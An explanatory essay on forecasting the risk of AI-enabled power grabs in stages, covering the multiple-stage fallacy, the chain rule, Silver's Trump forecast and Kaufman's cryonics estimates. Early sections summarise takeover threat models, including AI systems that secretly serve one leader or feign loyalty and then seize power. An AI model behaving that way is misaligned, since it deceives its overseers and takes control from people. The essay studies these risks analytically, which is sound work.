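# Estimating the risk of AI-enabled power grabs in stages: the multiple-stage fallacy and its opposite

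## What does it mean to estimate the chance of an AI-enabled power grab in stages?

An AI-enabled power grab is an event in which one person or a small group uses advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to take largely unchecked control of one or more states. When the target is a government, people usually call it an AI-enabled coup. No such event has happened so far, so we can only estimate how likely one is. One way is to make a direct estimate, a single probability for the whole event. The other is to make a staged estimate by listing the steps the event would need, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities.

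People disagree about estimating a risk by multiplying the probabilities of its stages, because the answer can come out far too small or far too large. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named one version of the mistake that makes it too small the "multiple-stage fallacy." To understand either mistake, we first need to know what the event is and which probabilities belong in the product.

### Power grabs, power concentration and AI takeover

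Coups without AI come in two main kinds, according to Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). In a military coup, officers order troops to occupy important buildings, threaten likely opponents and announce over the radio that they have won. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on their power, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020.

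Both kinds depend on other people going along. Even a small force, such as the 60 troops who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey in 1967, wins by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. (The example comes from *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.) In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to outperform top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could remove this dependence. AI systems in the army or the civil service might openly obey a single leader, or appear to serve the institution while secretly serving someone else. Or a handful of people might have sole access to capabilities that nobody else can match. Traditional coups need many conspirators, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also notes, and any of them might refuse.

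Extreme power concentration is different from a power grab, though writers often conflate the two. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define it by three conditions: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The most extreme case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is a world in which one country, company or even person holds almost all power.

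A power grab would not automatically lead to extreme concentration of power. As 80,000 Hours points out, no single institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government, so a group that seized one government could still be far from controlling them all. Power can also concentrate without a grab. A company might grow so rich that governments stop mattering much, or people might lose the ability to see what is going on and organise against it. Because either event can happen without the other, an estimate of the probability of one is not an estimate of the probability of the other.

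In an AI takeover, AI systems themselves take control from humanity, whereas in an AI-enabled power grab, the people directing them do. The difference is who ends up in charge, but some cases are hard to classify. A would-be dictator might rely on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and Forethought allows that such a coup could succeed for a while, until the AI systems seize power for themselves. That seems to be a power grab followed by an AI takeover.

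Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, lists several more such disagreements in her post *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*. Some people treat human power concentration and AI takeover as separate risks, while others think the distinction is not very meaningful. Some worry about one ruler or a few, others about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Some picture a company's chief executive, others a head of state. Two people who differ on these points can give very different probabilities even if they agree about what will happen.

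### The steps, and why people bother with them

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar introduced their report in April 2025 with two very basic threat models, one for AI-enabled coups and one for takeover by misaligned AI. An AI system is misaligned if it has goals its makers did not intend.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
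| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

The first step is the same in both columns, so someone who thinks superhuman AI is a century away should give both outcomes a low near-term probability, and evidence that it is close should raise both.

Counting past coups isn't enough to estimate the chance of an AI-enabled power grab. There were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, but mature democracies rarely see even an attempt. Forethought attributes this to soldiers there staying loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to do the same. An army of obedient machines would remove that protection, and we have no historical record of how often coups happen when they don't need human soldiers.

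Estimating in stages lets a forecaster use a historical analogy for the steps it fits and find other evidence for the rest. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. The military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule, six months after his coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 percent. As the paper acknowledges, humans carried out the whole coup. Chile is therefore some evidence about how quickly an elected government can fall once the armed forces turn on it, but not about whether anyone will build superhuman AI or who will control it.

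Estimating in steps also shows where two people disagree. Suppose Anna and Ben each put the chance of an AI-enabled coup by some date at 6% (the numbers are invented). Anna thinks superhuman AI is 80% likely by then. If it arrives, she gives a 15% chance that a small group controls it, and if that happens, a 50% chance that the group takes power. Ben gives 20%, 60% and 50% for the same steps. Both sets of numbers multiply to 6%. If a laboratory then credibly announces that it has built superhuman AI, Anna's estimate rises to 7.5% and Ben's to 30%. Their direct estimates matched even though they disagreed widely about who would end up controlling the technology.

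### The probability the argument needs

Anna's 15% was a conditional probability: the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. A more ordinary case makes the idea easier to check. A commuter keeps a diary for 100 working days. It rains on 30 of them. Her bus is late on 38, of which 24 are rainy and 14 are dry. The probability of a late bus is 0.38. The probability of a late bus *given rain* is 24 out of 30, or 0.8. In general, reading the upright bar as "given",

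P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

provided that P(A) is not zero. Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is a recipe for the chance that both things happen: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). For rain and a late bus that is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which matches the 24 days in the diary.

The recipe extends to longer lists. On 12 of those 24 wet days with a late bus she also misses her train, and on 9 of those 12 she misses a morning meeting as well. All four things happen on 9 days in 100, and the multiplication gives the same answer because each count cancels the next one's denominator:

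30/100 × 24/30 × 12/24 × 9/12 = 9/100

Written for any four events, this is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier stages having happened. The forecaster can put the stages in any order. A different order requires different conditional probabilities, but their correct product is the same.

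For a coup, the four events might be that (A) people develop AI that outperforms top experts in the relevant skills, (B) a small group controls it, (C) the group tries to seize power, and (D) the attempt succeeds. This list splits the last step of the threat model in two, because a group could control such a system without trying to seize power.

The condition on C matters a lot. Davidson does not think anyone at the leading AI companies is explicitly planning a coup today, according to the host's introduction to *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. That is reassuring about the present, but it is weak evidence about P(C | A and B), which concerns people who already have the means. Forethought suggests that many actors might be opportunists who would consider seizing power only once they found themselves able to.

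The conditions drop out of the formula when the events are independent. Two events are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other, so that P(B | A) = P(B). With four events, if each is independent of all the earlier ones taken together, the chain rule simplifies to P(A) × P(B) × P(C) × P(D), and a forecaster can estimate the probability of each event without considering the other events.

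The commuter's diary fails this test. Multiplying the overall chance of rain by the overall chance of a late bus gives 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114, less than half the true chance of both. The answer is too low because rain makes a late bus more likely, which is called positive dependence. If the bus company ran extra services in wet weather and buses were late less often in the rain, the dependence would be negative and the same multiplication would give too high an answer.

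Forethought's three risk factors (open loyalty to one leader, secret loyalty and exclusive access) are not independent either, according to its report. A chief executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him could have it build secret loyalties into the next generation of systems, and exclusive access to the best AI would make both kinds of loyalty easier to obtain. The report concludes that these interactions make the risk higher than it would be if the factors were independent. The interactions do seem to raise the risk, though the report does not say by how much.

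The remaining formula covers "or" instead of "and". How many days in the diary had rain or a late bus, or both? Adding 30 and 38 gives 68, which is too many, because the 24 days with both appear twice in the sum. The right answer is 44:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtracted term is the overlap, which is zero only when the two events cannot both happen. The formula is needed when the same outcome could come about by several routes. A single coup could use both hacked military robots and secretly loyal ones, and a forecaster who adds up a probability for each route will count that coup twice. Similarly, if a dictator's own AI systems later depose him, adding the chance of a power grab to the chance of an AI takeover counts that scenario twice.

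### Where the errors can come from

The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any events, however their causes are related, as long as the conditional probabilities exist. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the stages is therefore valid, and if the resulting estimate is wrong, the error is in the probabilities or in the list of stages.

The most common error in these numbers is probably using P(B) where the formula has P(B | A). This is easy to do because people are used to thinking about one event at a time.

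The list of steps can make the estimate too low or too high. If it includes a step that the outcome does not need, the product leaves out every way of reaching the outcome without that step, so the true probability may be higher. The true probability may be lower if the list omits something the outcome needs, because all the steps could then happen without the outcome following. The product equals the probability of the outcome only when the outcome requires every step and the steps together guarantee it.

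The coup model ends when the group has seized power, so it gives only the probability of seizure. For extreme power concentration, Stead and Hobbs's other two conditions must also hold, and each needs its own conditional probability. Entrenchment does not always follow a seizure. Davidson told AXRP about a case in Ghana where the military took over, met widespread dissatisfaction and ended up handing power back to a more democratic government. He adds that powerful AI might change this by replacing the people whose cooperation the soldiers needed. This is a reason to assign entrenchment a high conditional probability, but the step still belongs in the estimate. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentration of power alone does not establish catastrophe either, and a complete account has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction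 fail.

### A date, a place and a threshold

Even if a forecaster estimates and multiplies the stage probabilities without error, the result is hard to compare with another forecaster's until both have specified three things, the most obvious of which is the date. The host of The Cognitive Revolution reports Davidson's estimate as roughly 10% over the next 30 years, and the figure would mean very little without the 30-year period. Dividing it by six wouldn't give a five-year figure, because Davidson, on the same account, expects the risk to be concentrated in the period when AI has become extremely powerful and good governance has not yet caught up.

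Place matters because coups are common in some countries and almost unknown in others. Predicting a coup somewhere in the world with some help from AI is a much weaker claim than predicting one in the United States, and both are weaker than predicting that someone will take control of the whole world.

The threshold is the hardest of the three to define. Venezuela's executive coup has no agreed date, and 80,000 Hours calls the line between backsliding and an executive coup "blurry and political". Forecasters also have to decide how much AI involvement makes a coup AI-enabled. Forethought's scenarios range from robot armies to a head of state with unusually good campaign advice, and the probability is considerably higher if the campaign advice counts than if only robot armies do.

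Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, researchers who had published in top AI journals gave an aggregate forecast of 2047 for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave an even chance that human labour would be fully automated by 2116. A loosely worded list of steps could describe either as "when AI replaces human workers". A usable question about a power grab would need to be more specific, for example: by the end of 2045, will ten or fewer people, relying on AI systems for work that would otherwise need soldiers or officials, hold power over the United States government that neither courts, Congress nor elections can check?

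## What is the multiple-stage fallacy, and is it a fallacy?

The best-known staged estimate to go wrong is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the news site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump won it the following summer. Yudkowsky made the forecast his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy, and people still disagree about whether the fault lay in Silver's numbers or in multiplying stages at all.

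### Six coin flips

Silver called his article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online wiki entry, the stages were the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first two states to vote), the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates (who choose the nominee) and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 0.0156, or about 2%.

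By March 2016 Trump had got through the first four stages. On Silver's numbers his chance should then have been 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky pointed to this gap in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He had been warning against this kind of argument for some time under the name "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. Yudkowsky complained that people use the warning against this mistake to make any event look improbable, by breaking it into stages, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a tiny number.

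The gap between 25% and 74% is good evidence of a mistake, but not proof. A conditional probability covers every way in which the condition could come true. Trump might have barely survived the first four stages or won them easily, and Silver's 25% had to cover both. By March people knew which had happened. Silver could in principle have believed that Trump would have a 74% chance in a quarter of the cases where he survived and about 9% in the rest, which averages out at 25%. That would be an odd belief, and Arbital seems right that a low probability in August 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people, but that 50% for each of the last two stages probably was not.

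Correcting those two stages, however, only raises the forecast from 1.6% to 4.6%, if we keep the first four stages at 50% each and use the market's 74% for the last two combined. Anyone who thinks Trump's real chance in August 2015 was 10% or 30% has to find fault with the early stages as well.

### What Yudkowsky thinks goes wrong

Yudkowsky mainly objects to people multiplying unconditional probabilities. He suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when Silver should have pictured a Trump who had just beaten most of the field.

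Silver certainly knew the rule, but knowing it doesn't fully protect anyone from breaking it. Yudkowsky thinks we change our minds much less when we imagine a surprise than when we live through one. Someone who says "suppose Trump wins New Hampshire" in August will usually keep most of their August opinions about him, while someone who watches him win it in February won't.

Yudkowsky's next complaint is that the listed stages may not all be necessary, though he didn't think this had distorted Silver's estimate much. Arbital's entry gives the problem more weight, because Trump collected so many delegates that nobody fought him at the convention and the "endgame" never took place. That could just as well count as a conditioning error, because a candidate who arrives with a majority of the delegates has a close to 100% chance of surviving the convention, so 50% was the wrong number for that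 stage. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) give a cleaner example of a stage that a candidate can skip in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, where they point out that losing one stage needn't end a campaign. Trump, for example, lost Iowa to Ted Cruz.

The remaining complaint is that most people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so every extra stage lowers the product. Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being true, and someone who wants it to look doubtful splits it into 24 sub-claims that all have to hold. You give each one 95%, which seems generous, but the product is 0.95^24, or about 29%. To get back to 90%, you would have to give each sub-claim about 99.6%, and few people would do that 24 times in a row. Underestimating each sub-claim by less than five percentage points therefore lowers the overall estimate from 90% to 29%.

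Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this fallacy. For the market's 74% to be right, Trump needed roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. In the summer of 2015, either estimate would have seemed overconfident. A sceptic who wants a low answer also has an incentive to keep adding stages.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that overconfidence is much more common than underconfidence, so we should worry less about people being too timid. But here timidity produces overconfidence, because someone who is too cautious about each of 24 sub-claims ends up far too sure that the overall claim is false.

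Yudkowsky advises dropping the method altogether. He says he has never used it, and in a passage quoted on Arbital he calls it "a doomed methodology", arguing that even Nate Silver couldn't get away with it.

### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman deciding whether to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman worked out that signing up would cost him about $300 a year. He would pay at most about $10,000 a year for a revival that was certain to work, so signing up was worthwhile only if the chance of success was at least 1 in 33. He then listed about thirty things that could go wrong, from botched paperwork to a future in which nobody wanted to revive him, and gave each a probability.

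Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied within days in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), which reproduces Yudkowsky's complaints and answers them one at a time.

The objection about unconditional probabilities doesn't apply to Kaufman's estimates. A footnote to his 2011 post explains that every figure assumes none of the earlier failures has happened. For instance, his estimate of the chance that his cryonics company would go bust assumed that society hadn't collapsed. Kaufman wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed the footnote.

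He had tried to allow for imagined surprises, and gave a low probability to "it is too expensive to run me in simulation" because a civilisation that had got that far would have cheap and powerful computers. But he agreed that nobody can fully imagine having seen A, B and C happen, and he called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated the problem with Kaufman's figures, which implied only about a 3% chance that he would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If something that unlikely did happen, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful. People would then also be more likely to develop the technology to revive him, so most of the later chances of failure should fall. Kaufman would have had to look for explanations like this at each of his thirty steps.

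Kaufman didn't think he had left out any routes that mattered. He had assumed that a revived person would run as a computer simulation. He put the chance of physical revival, the obvious alternative, at under 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are toxic. As for middling numbers, he admitted that his first version had so many boxes marked "other" that together they gave him a 75% chance of failing for unspecified reasons, and he later cut them down. He denied being a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had fixed his 1 in 33 threshold before building the model.

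The best evidence on his side comes from a bus trip. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), Kaufman put a revised list of 24 questions to a group travelling back from a meetup in New York. Each question asked for the chance that a particular thing would prevent revival, assuming that nothing earlier on the list had. Six people, Kaufman included, finished with these answers:

| Person | Chance that freezing can't preserve enough of the brain | Overall chance of revival |
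|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 0% | 65% |
| Jim | 35% | 20% |
| Mick | 15% | 11% |
| Julia | 60% | 4% |
| Ben | 33% | 2% |
| Kaufman | 95% | 1 in 1,500 |

The same 24 questions produced answers from 65% down to less than 0.1%, so a long list doesn't force everyone to a low number. Kelly's chances of success must have averaged more than 98% per stage, which is the kind of boldness Yudkowsky thinks people lack. Kaufman's very low answer depends heavily on one line in the table, where he gave a 95% chance of failure. Without that line, his overall chance of success would be twenty times higher, about 1 in 75. He based the 95% on a neuroscientist's comments about damage to synapses during freezing, so his disagreement with the others was largely about brain chemistry.

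The sample is a small, friendly group who read their answers out to one another after each question, and nobody knows which of the six estimates is right. Four of the estimates were 11% or lower, which we'd expect if the list pushed people downwards, and equally if cryonics probably doesn't work.

According to Kaufman, Yudkowsky still regarded the revised list as a trick that manipulates people by "unpacking" the failures. The argument, made in the comments on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, is that someone could make cryonics look almost certain by lumping the failures into one or two big categories and splitting the ways of succeeding into ever finer ones. If people give each of a hundred independent routes a 1% chance because they refuse to go lower, the chance that at least one works comes out at 63%. Another commenter replied that unpacking is useful because it counteracts the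 planning fallacy, our habit of underestimating how much trouble a plan will run into, and thought it better to unpack both the failures and the successes than to unpack neither.

Kaufman also defended the method in general, using the example of a conversion funnel, the series of steps between someone seeing an advert and buying the product. Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop's website, 200 of them put something in the basket, 100 of those start to pay and 60 finish (the numbers are invented). The rates for the three steps are 20%, 50% and 60%, and multiplying them gives the correct overall rate of 6%. Kaufman says that companies routinely estimate conversion rates this way, and that the estimates are fairly accurate and much better than guessing the overall rate directly.

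He gives no figures for this, but it is easy to believe. However, funnels avoid most of the problems Yudkowsky describes. A company can count how many people reach each step, so its rates are automatically conditional, as in the commuter's diary. It can also check its estimate against real sales a week later. Silver had no large set of candidates like Trump to count. Funnels show that multiplying stages works when the numbers come from data, but they are little evidence of how well it works when the numbers are guesses.

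### The chain rule is still true

Some defenders of staged estimates joke that people who dismiss any product of stages are committing the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The joke makes a fair point, because the chain rule is a theorem and bad forecasts can't refute it. A critic who thinks a product is wrong ought to be able to say which probability or stage is at fault.

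Because the fallacy has a name, it is easy to dismiss an estimate without checking it for mistakes. Yudkowsky defines the fallacy as listing stages, giving them probabilities, multiplying and getting a small answer. An accurate staged estimate of an unlikely event also fits that description. One commenter under his post asked whether the fallacy is breaking an event into stages or making the particular mistakes he goes on to list. For example, Yudkowsky accused Kaufman of using unconditional probabilities, which he hadn't, and anyone who relied on the label would not have found that out.

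Missing routes probably get more attention than they deserve, because people usually list a step when the outcome more or less requires it. Nobody becomes the Republican nominee without surviving some scrutiny from the press, for example. With five earlier steps, there are 32 combinations of steps happening and not happening, and the product covers only the one in which all five happen. But when the outcome nearly guarantees that the steps happened, the other 31 combinations add very little to its probability. A forecaster still has to check each step, since winning Iowa turned out to be optional.

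Conditioning too little is harder to spot, because the error can come from an assumption that isn't on the list. Silver's forecast relied on patterns from earlier races, and Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, thinks he trusted political science too much in a year that broke its trends. Suppose a belief such as "the party establishment always stops outsiders in the end" influenced several of his six probabilities. He could easily imagine Trump winning New Hampshire, but it would be much harder to doubt the belief that made the win look unlikely and carry that doubt into stages five and six.

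We rarely estimate the chance of something in stages unless somebody disagrees with us about it. If a stage we thought doubtful comes true, that counts against our view and in favour of whoever said it would happen. An investor who has lost money betting against three companies should hesitate before betting against a fourth, even if her reasons this time have nothing to do with the first three. She has learned that the people on the other side of those trades tend to be right, though she may never work out what they knew.

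An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives each of six stages a 50% chance, as Silver did, while a rival gives each 90%. The forecaster thinks there is only a 10% chance that the rival is right. Four stages then come true. That was more than ten times as likely on the rival's estimates as on the forecaster's (0.66 against 0.06), so the forecaster should now think the rival is slightly more likely than not to be right, and should raise the chance that the last two stages both come true from 25% to about 55%. The forecaster can also take the rival's view into account before any stage has happened, which raises the chance of all six from 1.6% to 6.7%, about four times as high.

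This doesn't mean that we should always raise the later probabilities. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* points out that success at one stage of a campaign can also lower the odds at the next. Trump's early wins could have frightened his opponents into uniting behind a single candidate. Nor should we give a rival estimate much weight just because it exists, since someone will put 90% on almost anything. But too little updating seems the most serious criticism of staged estimates, since Kaufman was careful about his conditions and still admitted that he couldn't completely avoid it.

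### What one missed forecast can show

If Silver had made fifty forecasts like this one, each giving an event a 2% chance, we'd expect about one of those events to happen, so Trump's win alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Silver made a similar point in his May 2016 post-mortem, but according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he also wrote that his team hadn't just been unlucky and that its early forecasts were overconfident.

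There are better reasons to doubt the 2%, and they would have been just as good in August 2015. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam observe that every candidate faced obstacles much like Trump's, so the same reasoning would give each of the 17 candidates about a 2% chance. Those chances add up to only 34%, when they should add up to 100% because somebody had to win. Silver could have replied that other candidates had better than a 50% chance at each stage, but then 50% wasn't the neutral starting point it may have seemed. In a field of 17 equal candidates, each would need about a 62% chance at each of the six stages. Trump was also better placed than the average candidate, because he was ahead in the polls.

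Silver blamed his error on not having built a statistical model. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver's early odds were educated guesses expressed as percentages, and that there was little history to build a model from because the modern nomination system goes back only to 1972. Wang disagrees about the data, saying that the polls had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond them. On either account, the numbers were bad before anyone multiplied them. Someone who was sure in August 2015 that the party would stop Trump might well have said 2% without listing any stages. In early January 2016, before anyone had voted, Silver still gave Trump only 12% or 13%.

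The case against Silver's forecast is strong, but one failed forecast is weak evidence against the method. Yudkowsky offers two examples, and only Silver's has an outcome, since nobody has yet revived a frozen person. Silver's forecast also became famous because it failed, whereas a staged estimate that gave a candidate a 2% chance before he lost would attract little attention. To show a general bias, someone would have to collect many staged estimates, including the unremarkable ones, and check whether the things given 2% happened much more often than one time in fifty. The existing evidence is mostly anecdotal, and some of it favors the method. In the discussion that followed Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, which ran large forecasting tournaments, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

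In the presidential race before Trump's, Silver criticized experts for dismissing the businessman Herman Cain too confidently. Cain dropped out a month later. Silver decided that he had been too kind to outsiders, "over-learned" the lesson, and dismissed Trump. Anyone who gives up staged estimates because of Trump may also be overreacting to a single case, in the opposite direction.

One general argument that six stages are too many is itself a staged estimate with six middling numbers, so anyone it convinces ought to distrust it. In that argument, you have a 90% chance of not setting the first probability too low. The later ones are harder because you have to imagine more and more, so your chances fall to 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%. Multiplying all six gives only an 8% chance that you set none of them too low. The argument also leaves out the chance that you set some of the other stages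 too high.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) is a staged estimate of the chance that people will soon build AI able to transform the economy. It cites Silver's mistake and discusses whether Trump's chance at the sixth stage was still 50% once he had got through five. To check that its list of seven events didn't guarantee a tiny answer, the paper repeats the estimate with a deadline of 2100 and gets about 41%, an average of 88% per event. This is a sensible test that other forecasters could copy. It shows that the list can produce a large number when the inputs are large, but it can't show that the inputs for 2043 were right, because the same two people supplied both sets. If they conditioned too little the first time, they may have done so again.

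## How can a staged estimate come out too low?

We don't know Trump's true chance of winning the nomination in August 2015, so we can't say exactly how far below it Silver's 2% estimate was. In an invented example, we can set the true probability in advance and see how a careful-looking calculation gets it wrong. The numbers below are not estimates of the risk of a real power grab.

### Two kinds of world

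Suppose a power grab takes the four stages of the coup model: people develop AI that outperforms top experts, a small group controls it, the group tries to seize power, and the attempt succeeds. There is a 0.3 probability that the world favours concentration of power, in which case each stage has a probability of 0.8. Otherwise, each stage has a probability of 0.2. Nobody can tell which kind of world they live in. Within either kind, the stages are independent, so someone who knew which kind they lived in would learn nothing about the later stages from the earlier ones.

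Since nobody does know, the probability of any one stage, taken alone, is an average of the two:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

A forecaster could correctly estimate a probability of 0.38 for each of the four stages without thinking about the two kinds of world. If she then multiplies the four probabilities as though the stages were independent, she gets 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.38, or 2.1%.

To find the true probability, we calculate the chance that all four stages occur in each kind of world and then average the results. That chance is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, in the favourable world and 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, in the other.

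0.3 × 0.4096 + 0.7 × 0.0016 = 0.124

The true probability is 12.4%, about six times the forecaster's answer, even though she was right about every stage. Her mistake was to multiply averages. No stage has a 38% chance in either kind of world, so her product isn't the right probability for either. Nearly all of the 12.4% comes from the favourable world, where all four stages happen together about two times in five.

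The chain rule gives the same answer if we use the right conditional probabilities:

| Stage | Chance that the world is favourable, given the earlier stages | Probability of this stage, given the earlier stages | Probability of all stages so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 12.4% |

The probabilities in the third column rise because each success is evidence that the world is the favourable one. A stage is four times as likely to succeed in the favourable world as in the other (0.8 against 0.2), so by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, each success multiplies the odds of the favourable world by four. The odds start at 3 to 7 and rise with each success to 12 to 7, then 48 to 7, then 192 to 7. Odds of 12 to 7 are a probability of 12/19, or 0.63, so the second stage has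 a probability of 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.2, which is 0.58. The probability for a stage can never go above 0.8, its chance of success in the favourable world.

The stages in this example tend to occur together only because they all depend on what kind of world it is. None of them causes the next, whereas in the commuter's diary rain slows buses down. Someone who asks whether stage one makes stage two happen will correctly answer no, but may wrongly conclude that the stages are independent.

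### Moving only halfway

Few forecasters would leave all four numbers at 0.38. Most raise the later ones somewhat, but not enough if Yudkowsky is right. The example shows how much this lowers the final estimate.

A forecaster who moves halfway from 0.38 to the right answer each time would give the last three stages 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58, when the correct numbers are 0.58, 0.72 and 0.78. Her numbers are 83%, 76% and 74% of what they should be, and most of us would be pleased to be that close on a question like this. But the shortfalls multiply, so her overall estimate is 5.8%, which is 47% of the right answer.

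A longer list makes it worse. Here is the same invented world with two, four and eight stages:

| Number of stages | True probability | Forecaster who moves halfway | Multiplying as if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 18% | 14% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 0.7% | 0.04% |

With eight stages, the true chance is 1 in 20, but the forecaster who treats the stages as independent reports about 1 in 2,300. The one who moves halfway to the correct conditional probabilities is still too low by a factor of seven. So two people who agree about the world and understand conditional probability can reach very different estimates simply because one of them listed more stages.

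The halfway figure is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy, and experiments would be needed to find out how far people actually move. Someone who moved nine-tenths of the way would get 10.8% on the four-stage list, which is close enough for almost any purpose.

The strength of the link matters at least as much. Suppose each stage had a probability of 0.5 in the favourable world and about 0.33 in the other. Each stage would still have an overall probability of 0.38, and the stages would still depend on each other, but the true chance of all four would be 2.7%. Multiplying as if they were independent gives 2.1%, so the correction is small. People who defend a high estimate sometimes point out only that the stages are correlated. A sceptic can agree and still reasonably think that the correlation is weak. They need to argue about how much the stage probabilities differ between the two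 worlds, because that difference produced the earlier factor of six.

### What the single-stage probabilities can't tell us

Suppose the forecaster knows that each stage has a probability of 0.38 but not how the stages depend on each other. How high or low could the joint probability be?

The mathematicians George Boole and Maurice Fréchet worked out the answer long ago. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, gives a new way of proving it and of building the cases in which the limits are reached. For n stages with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the limits are:

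max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n stages) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

Four stages at 0.38 each sum to 1.52. Subtracting 3 gives a negative number, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is 0.38, so any overall probability from 0 to 38% is consistent with what the forecaster knows.

If the first stage happens in 38 of 100 equally likely futures, the joint probability of all four stages depends on how much they overlap. It is 38% if the other three stages happen in exactly the same 38 futures, and 0 if the second stage happens only in futures where the first doesn't. Any amount of overlap between these extremes is possible. Independence is one such amount and gives 2.1%, while the two-world example has more overlap and gives 12.4%.

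Treating the stages as independent is a strong assumption about how they are related, though people often use the independent product as a neutral default when they don't know the relationship. Because the product, 2.1%, is so close to the bottom of the range, it can be too high by at most 2.1 percentage points but too low by almost 36.

The same lopsidedness appears when the stages are likely. If four stages each have a probability of 0.9, each fails in 10 futures out of 100. At most 40 futures then contain any failure, so all four stages happen in at least 60. The limits are 60% and 90%, and the independent product, 66%, is near the bottom of that range. This doesn't show that the true probability is usually higher than the product, because the limits only show which values are possible, not which are likely. If one stage's success makes another less likely, the true probability will be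 below the product.

If a forecaster checks the stages in pairs and finds that every pair is independent, the range of possible joint probabilities narrows, and *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) shows by how much. In our example, the joint probability could then be at most 0.38 × 0.38, or 14%, but it could still be as low as zero.

Stages can be independent in every pair but not as a group, so multiplying their separate probabilities can give too low an estimate. Suppose you toss two fair coins and consider three events: the first lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two match. Each has a probability of one half, and any two are independent, as you can check by counting the four possible results. Multiplying the three probabilities gives one eighth. But if both coins land heads, they must match, so the true probability of all three events is one quarter.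 The chain rule avoids this error by using the probability of each stage given *all* the earlier ones.

### What could link the stages of a power grab

A shared cause can upset a forecast, as it did in the American election of 2016. Individual polls are unreliable, but averaging many of them largely cancels their errors, provided the errors have different causes. This worked well in the 2012 election. In 2016, however, almost all the polls in the swing states overstated Hillary Clinton's support by two to six percent (Quanta Magazine, 2016). A forecaster who treated each state's polls as a separate test would have thought it close to impossible for nearly all of them to be wrong in the same direction, but a single cause that affected most of them made it quite possible.

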